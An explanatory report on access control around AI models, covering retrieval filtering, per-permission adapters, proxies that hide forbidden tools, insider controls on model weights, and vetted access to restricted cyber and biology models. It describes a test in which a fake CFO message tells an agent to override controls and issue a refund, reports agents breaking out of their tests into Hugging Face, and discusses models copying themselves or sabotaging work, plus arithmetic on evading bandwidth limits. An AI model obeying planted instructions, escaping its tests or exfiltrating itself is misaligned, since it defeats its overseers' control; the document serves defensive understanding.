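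Even perfect filtering controls only what the model reads. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant instructions in a document that everyone is allowed to open, and that the model may follow them.

### One adapter for each group

Under the intersection rule, only one person could use a model trained on all three documents. A company can avoid this by keeping what the model learns from each document separate. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software can add to a model without changing the model's own weights. *AdapterSwap* (2024) groups documents by permission and trains one adapter on each group, so each adapter has the same access rules as its documents. For each question, the system picks the relevant adapters.

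The company would train one adapter for each of the three documents above. A could use only the first adapter, B the first two, C all three and D only the third, so all four would get some benefit. Ordinary software outside the model would decide which adapters to load. If B lost the right to read the second document, the system would stop loading the second adapter for B.

The number of adapters depends on how many different permission lists the company has. Ten roles can combine in up to 1,023 ways (2^10 − 1), though a real company would use far fewer. Each combination in use needs its own training run, and some would have too few documents to teach a model much. Answering C's questions might also require facts from two adapters, neither of which was trained on the other's documents.

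*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a variation called LOCKET, which trains some adapters on the original data and others on a protected version, for example with private details masked. A user without full permission can still get an adapter that covers the general subject. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against going further and dividing the model's own parameters by privilege, because privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability without making the model worse. Adapters partly avoid this problem by leaving the original model intact.

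### Hiding forbidden tools

The same question applies to the actions an agent takes. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested whether a model would avoid using a forbidden tool that it could see. The test had 507 tools for jobs such as payments, messaging and managing user accounts, and 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the CFO messaged an agent meant only for data analysis and told it to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

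Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received a list of permitted and forbidden tools that didn't indicate which were which. In the second, the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy, placed much like a company's AI gateway, removed the forbidden tools from the list before it reached the model. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

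| Model | No guidance | Rules in the prompt | Tools hidden by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the paper's tests, models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases without guidance and in 4–37% with a clear prohibition. The abstract incorrectly gives the higher range as the result when models were told not to use those tools.

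Those figures are probably still higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the test forced the models to pick a tool. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the rules in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, compared with only 13% for Llama. The freedom to decline therefore helps some models much more than others.

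The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because hidden tools aren't on the list the model selects from. The proxy also checks permission again when a call arrives, in case the model invents a tool's name or an attacker supplies one. In Uppala's setup, this check took about 1.5 milliseconds, and the proxy never blocked a permitted call. Hiding tools had mixed effects on legitimate work. Compared with no guidance, Llama's success rate on permitted tasks rose from 73.6% to 82.1%, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%.

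The guarantee, like an OAuth scope, covers which tools an agent can call but not how it uses them, so an agent with the refund tool could still refund the wrong customer. Uppala also assumes that nobody has stolen the key used to prove an agent's role or tampered with the list of tools.

### When the permissions are wrong

Enforcement outside the model reliably checks whether a person is on the access list, but if the list includes the wrong people, it will let them in. A file about layoffs saved in the wrong folder may go unnoticed for years, but an assistant with permission-filtered retrieval can find it the first time an employee asks about job security, and every permission check will pass. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and that companies need ways to detect this.

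A model trained to recognize sensitive material might withhold the file, because it responds to what the text says as well as where it is saved. That ability matters most when one document contains both harmless and secret information. A quarterly report might include sales trends that any analyst may know and a planned acquisition that only executives may know. A rule that applies to whole documents would either show the analyst the acquisition plan or hide the sales trends.

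Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, trained models to answer such questions with a level of detail suited to the person's role. During training, a second model judged the answers and penalized those that disclosed a forbidden fact, even in reworded or rounded form. After training, Qwen 2.5 14B leaked forbidden facts in 6.3% of its answers on synthetic company records, compared with 46.5% when it only had the policy in its prompt. Training helped Llama 3.1 8B much less on clinical notes, where 38.4% of its answers still leaked. The researchers counted a vague answer as correct if it contradicted nothing in the records, so their scores don't measure how much detail authorized people lost.

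Training a model to enforce access rules still requires accurate labels. Srivastav and colleagues had to mark which facts were sensitive, and for whom, before they could train and test their models. They also used nested roles, in which each level could see everything the level below could, but in a real company finance and HR each hold information the other may not see. When the policy changes, a company may have to retrain the model, whereas it could edit an access list in minutes.

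For the quarterly report, then, the company can withhold the whole document from the analyst's assistant, or let the assistant read it and accept that the acquisition will sometimes leak. Withholding it seems clearly right for an acquisition, where one leak could ruin the deal, but accepting some leaks may be reasonable for something like next month's cafeteria budget. A company can often avoid the choice by preparing a version of the report without the acquisition and giving analysts access to that. A model can write the first draft, and a person can check it before anyone asks a question. The ordinary access rules then apply to the edited copy, and the analyst's assistant never receives the original.

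## How do AI developers limit their own staff's access to models?

AI developers have to guard their models' weights as well as their own documents, and their employees are the people best placed to take the weights. A company that rents a model from a supplier can leak its documents through the model, but it never has the weights. Some of a developer's employees also use models long before the public can, and some can rewrite the instructions of a model that millions of people already use.

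| Access | What a dishonest employee could do | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Run the model elsewhere, without filters or logs, or retrain it to drop its refusals | No |
| Query an unreleased model | Use abilities the public doesn't have yet, or collect answers to train an imitation | It can close the account but can't recall the answers |
| Change a live model's instructions or settings | Alter what every user reads, or switch off a filter | It can restore the old settings within minutes, once someone notices |

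Few people need to copy weights, and only occasionally, so a developer can make copying slow without disrupting much work. It can't do the same with queries, which research staff send all day.

### A second person's approval

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company applied them as a precaution because it hadn't established whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

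One control is multi-party approval, which requires at least two authorized people to consent to a sensitive action. An employee who needs access to a model's weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request at the time. The permission then expires automatically, like other just-in-time access. Stating a reason is more useful here than in an automatic system because a colleague who knows the work can question it.

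How much the second person adds depends on how many people can play that part. Suppose a thief has taken over one engineer's account, and each colleague's account has an independent 2% chance of being under the thief's control as well. If only one colleague can approve the engineer's requests, the thief succeeds 2% of the time. If any of 30 colleagues can approve them, the figure is much higher:

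1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

A short list of approvers is therefore safer, but engineers will wait longer when the approvers are asleep or on vacation. The calculation also leaves out honest approvers who don't read what they approve, and a thief with a plausible reason may need only one of them.

Multi-party approval also makes monitoring easier. When nobody has standing access, the security team can treat any download without a matching approval as an attack. That isn't possible when hundreds of engineers have standing access, because a download at any hour could be legitimate.

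An employee could try to get around the rule by editing the software that enforces it. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems. It also requires signed changes and a named team responsible for each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Giving it much more authority would be unwise, because it could then approve changes to the controls on its own weights.

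### Approved programs only

Anthropic also applies default deny to software through allowlisting, so its staff's devices run only programs on an approved list. If a thief tricks an engineer into opening a malicious file, the attack fails if the laptop blocks the file from running.

Anthropic says that allowlisting, together with software that monitors devices for attacks, blocks less sophisticated malware, and that in the industry's experience such controls work particularly well against unauthorized or malicious software. But engineers need programming languages on their laptops, and an approved language will generally run whatever script the user gives it. Allowlisting also does little to stop an employee who means to steal, because ordinary programs can copy text into a note or upload a file.

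### Slowing the way out

The control that Anthropic considers most unusual limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes stealing them slow. The time is the size in bits divided by the rate. For one terabyte:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^8 bits a second (100 megabits) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits a second (1 megabit) = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

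These rates are illustrative. Anthropic calls its own limits preliminary and expects them to become low enough over time that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights undetected.

The 93 days are useful only if somebody notices the theft in that time. Anthropic relies on unusual bandwidth use to reveal a theft, so it needs to know what normal use looks like. A download at full speed stands out, but a thief could send the data slowly enough to look like normal traffic. Anthropic reports that setting up the limits forced it to work out how data flows out of its systems, which has already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

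The sum is also based on the files at full size, but a thief could shrink them first. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding every weight to 4 bits would cut the files to a quarter of their size. The rounded model usually works somewhat less well.

| Outbound limit | One terabyte | The same weights at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
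| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all connections. If a company instead limits each of ten connections to 1 megabit a second, a thief who can use all ten needs only 2.3 days instead of 23. A limit also has no effect on someone who carries a drive out of the building, and a developer that runs its model in a partner's data center depends on the partner's limits. Anthropic says that such partners must have equivalent security controls.

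A very low limit on outgoing data would block the model's answers to users. Suppose a group of machines serves 10,000 users at once and sends each about 200 bytes of text a second. Those answers total 16 megabits a second, so a limit of 1 megabit a second would block most of them. At 16 megabits a second, a thief could copy a terabyte in under six days, but doing so would use the whole limit and block users' answers, and the users would complain. Machines that store weights but don't serve customers can have much tighter limits.

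Anthropic thinks it may eventually have to keep model weights on networks with no outside connection. That would prevent anyone from stealing the weights over the internet, but a model on such a network couldn't serve customers online, so this setup would suit a model in storage or training better than one in use.

### Which insiders the rules are meant to stop

Anthropic's standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and some attacks by states. It also covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as employees without permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

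The exclusion is larger than it sounds because it covers the people who can request temporary access through the two-person procedure. The procedure makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its standard is enough to stop them. That is more candid than promising to stop everyone, and the company says it will keep working on defenses against more sophisticated insiders. But a reader who sees "two-party control" on a list of safeguards could easily assume that the standard covers a dishonest engineer on the team that handles the weights.

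Researchers at RAND set out a scale for comparing such promises in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who try many targets and spend little effort on each;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies;
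5. the operations that those agencies treat as top priorities.

Anthropic's ASL-3 list of attackers seems closest to level 3's, but without the best-placed insiders. The scale describes what a developer's defenses can withstand, and outsiders can rarely check that. A developer can install every control on a list and still fall short of a level because staff have found ways around them. Anthropic says its remaining work includes reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways to bypass them.

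### Using a model before its release

An unreleased model may have abilities that no public model has, while its filters are still unfinished. Developers have to give testers access to the model in that state.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, treats copying a model's weights and querying the model separately. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logs. For querying, it limits access to authorized staff, regularly reviews the controls, monitors use and limits the rate of requests. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" also monitor and log the granting of access, but it does not commit to doing so. An investigator would need that log to find out who gave a particular employee access.

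Rate limits slow down anyone trying to build an imitation of a model from its answers. If that takes a million answers, one employee limited to 500 questions a day would need about five and a half years. But an engineer who works through AI agents can send hundreds of queries in an afternoon, so the developer may have to allow 10,000 a day, which cuts the time to 100 days. As agents do more of the work, rate limits offer less protection unless the developer also monitors the content of the queries.

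Having a person approve each query isn't practical. If 1,000 researchers each send 50 queries a day and each query takes a minute to approve, the approvals would take 833 hours a day, the full-time work of about 100 people.

A developer's own policy may also place few limits on internal use until a model is very dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability can't go to customers until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework extends the safeguard requirement to development only at the higher "Critical" threshold, where it applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

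That distinction became important in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, including isolated testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company tightened security because of this evidence and because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research systems and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

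OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. Those two steps could take an hour, in which 4.5 terabytes could leave over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. That is more than enough for the model in the calculation above. At 100 megabits a second, only 45 gigabytes could leave, or 4.5% of that model. Limiting outbound bandwidth and raising alerts quickly are therefore each much more useful when a company does both.

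In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. The older framework let a model below the Critical threshold pass to the rest of the company without a decision, and the review closes part of this gap. Its value will depend on how often reviewers reject a model, particularly when a release date is near.

### Outsiders with an employee's access

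While developers were restricting their staff's access, they were also giving access to more outsiders. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

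Each account given to an outside evaluator is one more that a thief could take over, and an evaluator who moves between rival developers could unintentionally carry secrets between them. But evaluators can examine the conduct of the people in charge, which ordinary access controls handle badly. A chief executive who wants to bypass a rule can probably find a second person to approve it, but an evaluator doesn't work for that executive and can publish what they saw.

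The bank comparison is generous in one respect, because a bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas these evaluators are there because the developers agreed to it. What the evaluators can learn also depends on what they can access. An evaluator who can query a model but can't read the logs of who else used it will learn a lot about the model but little about how staff use it.

### Changing a model that people are using

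Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics. xAI said that the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the person who made it had no authorization and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. The company didn't name the person.

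This took only a few sentences of ordinary text in the system prompt, which reached every conversation at once without anyone copying or retraining the model. The prompt is therefore a tempting target for an employee with a political cause, and it is easy to underrate because editing it feels much less serious than handling the weights.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The added checks get closest to the cause. xAI already had a review process, and an employee got past it, so the question is whether the production system itself will now refuse a prompt that nobody has reviewed. A company can build that with the same signing and promotion steps that a registry uses for model files. The prompt would then need a second person's approval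 before the serving system loaded it.

Publishing the prompt is a weaker safeguard, because outsiders can't easily tell whether Grok is running the published version, and someone who slips a change past the reviewers is unlikely to publish it. Publication does help with changes that the company approves but users might object to. The monitoring team also matters, since xAI says this change happened at around 3:15 in the morning, when few colleagues would have been watching. xAI could easily have blocked prompt changes at night unless a second person approved them.

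### What employees have taken

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee involved trade secrets about chips and software, not model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that period, Ding was in talks to become a Chinese company's chief technology officer, and later founded another.

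Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August because there was too little evidence that he intended or knew the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stand. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one day less than a year and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

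Outbound limits would not have helped here. At 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages would come to 200 megabytes, which would take only 27 minutes to send even at 1 megabit a second. An alarm for bulk copying might not have helped either. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 files in just under a year, or about one and a half a day on average, though he may have uploaded them in batches. A check on where the files were going would have been more likely to work, since an engineer rarely needs to send confidential designs to a personal account.

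Background checks at hiring would probably not have flagged Ding. Reuters reports that he joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, started stealing three years later, when the first Chinese company approached him. OpenAI's framework combines screening with continued monitoring for unusual activity, which could help the company detect someone who changes after joining.

Two other details of the case remain allegations from the indictment. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors said that Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on a company laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them. This supposedly evaded Google's leak-detection software. If so, allowlisting wouldn't have stopped the copying either, because almost any list of approved programs would include a note-taking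 program.

Prosecutors also alleged that in December 2023 Ding let another Google employee use Ding's badge to enter a Google building, which made it look as though Ding was at work in the United States while actually in China. The verdict doesn't settle whether this happened, because the jury could convict Ding of theft without accepting it. The method would work against many companies, because a badge reader records only where the badge is, so an employee with a helper on site can fake their location from a distance. A company could catch this by comparing badge records with the network each person's laptop is using, provided it keeps both records and someone looks for contradictions.

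### A recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations with a hidden device. This account comes mostly from prosecutors. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed the engineer, who was not authorized to enter, near the room about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it recorded the engineer checking behind the television.

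OpenAI fired the engineer and says it has no indication that this person improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The FBI was still investigating when OpenAI made the statement.

If the complaint is right, the engineer's use of OpenAI's internal AI tools deserves as much attention as the device. The complaint describes several queries to a productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing a court filing, that the engineer also used an employee AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them would probably meet Saudi ministers. Any employee might reasonably ask which rooms are free, but a spy could combine the answers to such queries to work out where and when to listen. Rules that are applied to each request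 separately can miss this, for the same reason they can miss an employee who works out the director's salary from two permitted documents.

A microphone also picks up conversations, which never pass through a policy enforcement point. Executives discussing a new training method may reveal more of value to a rival than a file would, and the company can restrict access to that discussion only by controlling who enters the room.

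### How much can everyone see?

Long before the device turned up, some OpenAI employees thought too many colleagues could read too much. AsiaOne cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now easily search that much material.

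OpenAI's reply only partly answers the complaint. The company says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared one doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models, and that it has restricted access to sensitive work. Even if all of that is true, an ordinary engineer might still be able to read a good deal that would help a competitor. Ding's theft shows that material other than weights can be worth stealing. But the sources are anonymous, some of what they describe is in the past, and outsiders can't see who can read what today.

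The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about the systems used to test models months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time.

### What the controls cost

Those executives were making a trade-off between speed and security that every developer faces. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom AsiaOne quotes, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. A developer that makes its researchers wait loses time immediately, but may never find out about the theft it prevented.

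OpenAI says its new requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Many tasks involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August because OpenAI hadn't moved them to more secure systems. One of AsiaOne's sources says OpenAI also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security that month. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

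Some of the loss is harder to measure. Researchers get ideas from projects they don't work on, and fix mistakes they happen to notice in other people's code. Secrecy can also hide dangers, such as a badly isolated test, from the staff most likely to object and warn executives. Restricting access to a model's weights is a particular problem for safety researchers, who often need the weights to study how the model works internally. OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which suggests that it saw the risk of locking these researchers out.

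It makes sense for a developer to start with controls that disrupt little work compared with the damage they prevent. Requiring a second approval to copy weights or change a live system prompt affects a few people a few times a week. Restricting access to code and research documents slows nearly everyone, nearly all the time, so a developer has more reason to be selective. It could leave most code open to staff and restrict the training methods that give it a lead over competitors.

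### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now cover how developers protect and use their models internally. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house, as it would before a release. It must also send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

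SB 53 doesn't specify how many people must approve a download or how fast data may leave. Developers choose their own controls, but the law holds them to what they publish. This gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording, such as "may monitor" instead of "monitors".

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and the code gives companies a recognized way to show compliance. For unreleased models, signatories commit to keeping a record of every device and location that holds the weights, and to monitoring access to them. They also agree to limit interface access to the people and software that need it, require multi-factor login, and audit those permissions at least every six months. Staff who could access the weights must undergo background checks.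 The code treats models themselves as possible insider threats, because a model could try to copy itself or sabotage its developer's work. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same aims.

OpenAI's framework is meant to meet both sets of rules, and it follows the code's headings closely. It applies mainly to released models, and "in some cases" to the risk of a model in internal use circumventing oversight. It addresses very large harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The California law and the security part of the EU code concentrate on weights and unreleased models. An employee who rewrote a released chatbot's system prompt would probably break the company's own rules without touching the weights or an unreleased model.

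## How do AI developers choose outside users for restricted models?

A developer knows much less about its customers than about its employees, whom it can interview, supervise and fire. A customer may have given only an email address and a payment card. This hardly matters for most uses of a model, but the danger of some requests depends almost entirely on who is asking.

Some AI abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a hospital's security team might ask a model to find a flaw in the hospital's login page and write a program that exploits it, to check that a suspected flaw is real, but a criminal could send the same request. A filter that checks only the text can't tell the two apart, so it either blocks the security team or helps the criminal. Biology raises the same problem, because work on a vaccine and work on a weapon can start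 with similar questions about a virus.

Under vetted access, a developer gives a restricted model only to people or organizations that pass identity and purpose checks. A purpose stated with a request is hard to verify, so the developer asks about it earlier, in an application it can take time to check. The weakness is that later decisions rely on the applicant's answer still being true.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

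OpenAI began vetting users for security work in February 2026 through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which at first relied on automated identity checks. In April, it added higher levels of access for people willing to do more to show that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams, for work such as analyzing malware and checking that security fixes work. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including controlled research into new vulnerabilities. Approved users still get some refusals, but fewer, and how much they gain depends on the model.

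| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval for this model |

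Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a self-employed researcher who passes every check still gets the same refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as a member of the public.

A company applies to OpenAI once for all its staff. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

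Approval has no effect until the company switches it on. For a request through the API, the conditions amount to this:

The developer reduces a model's refusals if the organization has approval for the access tier, the organization's owner has enabled the tier for the project, the request specifies the tier, and the tier covers the model.

For GPT-6 Cyber, also require
    separate approval for that model
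    and a network address on the approved list.
```

Requiring each request to specify the tier prevents a program from getting reduced refusals by accident, but a thief with a stolen key could specify it too. The address list is much more useful against theft, but among these models it applies only to GPT-6 Cyber.

None of these conditions checks what a request is for. Some filters still run, even for Red users, but beyond them OpenAI relies heavily on the customer's promises. Under OpenAI's terms for organizations, a customer may give access only to its own staff, and only for authorized defensive work. The customer can't share its credentials and must immediately report any suspected misuse of them. It is responsible for everything done with them, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its discretion without a refund. OpenAI says it doesn't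 expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

### Keeping the account with the person who passed

An identity check shows who applied for access, but somebody else may be using the account six months later. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes how OpenAI checks applicants and then secures their logins. Persona, an identity-checking company, helps establish who the applicant is from a government ID and other evidence, such as the health of their device. After that, a physical security key protects each login.

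Biometric Update reported that individual members would need a physical key from September 1, 2026. OpenAI now gives October 1 as the deadline for existing users. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the secret must stay on the physical key. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the login or remove the protection, so a thief can't trick them into doing so. A user who loses every key needs a saved recovery code and has to wait 48 hours. But a thief can still get in by tricking a user into approving a login with the real key, as in the fake helpdesk calls Microsoft described.

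Users can lose access by switching off the security settings or removing their last qualifying key. To regain it, they must fix the problem and verify their identity again, and OpenAI doesn't promise to reapprove them. Support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. This makes the system harder to manipulate, but it hurts people who are rejected by mistake. OpenAI has already removed some individual Blue users by mistake because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply.

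### One Anthropic model under two names

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in tests, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially offered it only to a short list of partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, these included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organizations. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

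In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that wider access would need very robust safeguards, and that Anthropic had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it called a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use".

These two statements can both be true. A filter that lets defenders through and stops attackers is very hard to build. Fable 5 had a cruder filter that blocked dual-use security work for everyone, so anyone who needed to do that work still had to get access to Mythos.

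Anthropic has since released Fable and Mythos models in pairs, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Each pair is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the safeguards worked in September's version. Anyone could use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but if they asked it to write an exploit, test a system's defenses by attacking it or search a compiled program for flaws, the safeguards passed the request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models.

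Since each pair shares a model, the difference in test scores gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Most users would hardly notice that 0.7-point gap. The safeguards would affect a security tester far more than either gap suggests, because they redirect much of the job's work.

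Security teams now apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which also reduces the safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work and state that they have the security controls their tier requires. As with OpenAI, each organization submits one application, and independent researchers can get only the program's "Defense" access. An administrator then chooses which staff get a seat or, for requests through the API, which workspaces the approval covers.

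In an approval email that a customer posted online, Anthropic (2026) warned that approval applies only to the organization ID it names. An employee who signs in to a personal workspace still faces the ordinary blocks. Approval never covers ransomware development, mass data theft or the systems that attackers use to control hacked computers.

Anthropic requires participants to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. For Mythos, the default is 30 days. This is awkward for security teams whose prompts describe unfixed flaws, so Anthropic has a system that stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account and runs automated checks there. By default, the customer does any human review. This works well if a dishonest employee is misusing the model, but much less well if the customer itself is misusing it.

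Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's benefits to people who can't use it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model. The company's Claude Security product runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't use the scan to request an exploit. In terms of the policy function, this restricts the action instead of the subject, so Anthropic needs to know less about who is asking. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who submitted someone else's code, so this approach depends on customers scanning only code they own.

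### Exemptions for biologists

Anthropic's public models also have classifiers for biology, programs that scan requests for dangerous content. The company says its latest classifiers interrupt harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than those it launched with Fable 5. But questions about life-science research and development, which include much of what a professional biologist would want to ask, still go to an Opus model.

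In June, The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned to let selected researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. By September, the plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted researchers access to Mythos instead. Anthropic worked with the US government to enroll the first participants, and other life scientists can now apply. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research, but all other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist can't use the approval to write exploits. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, each program has its own eligibility criteria.

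For its biology program, OpenAI checks an applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and requires the research to be consistent with the institution's mission. The mission requirement is harder to fake than an ordinary statement of purpose, because OpenAI can compare the application with what the institution is known to do. OpenAI learns less from it about individual researchers, any of whom might have other plans.

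### A guessed address

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a list of approved organizations, but unauthorized users seem to have gained access the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few members of a private online forum had been using it since April 7, the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. The group also gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

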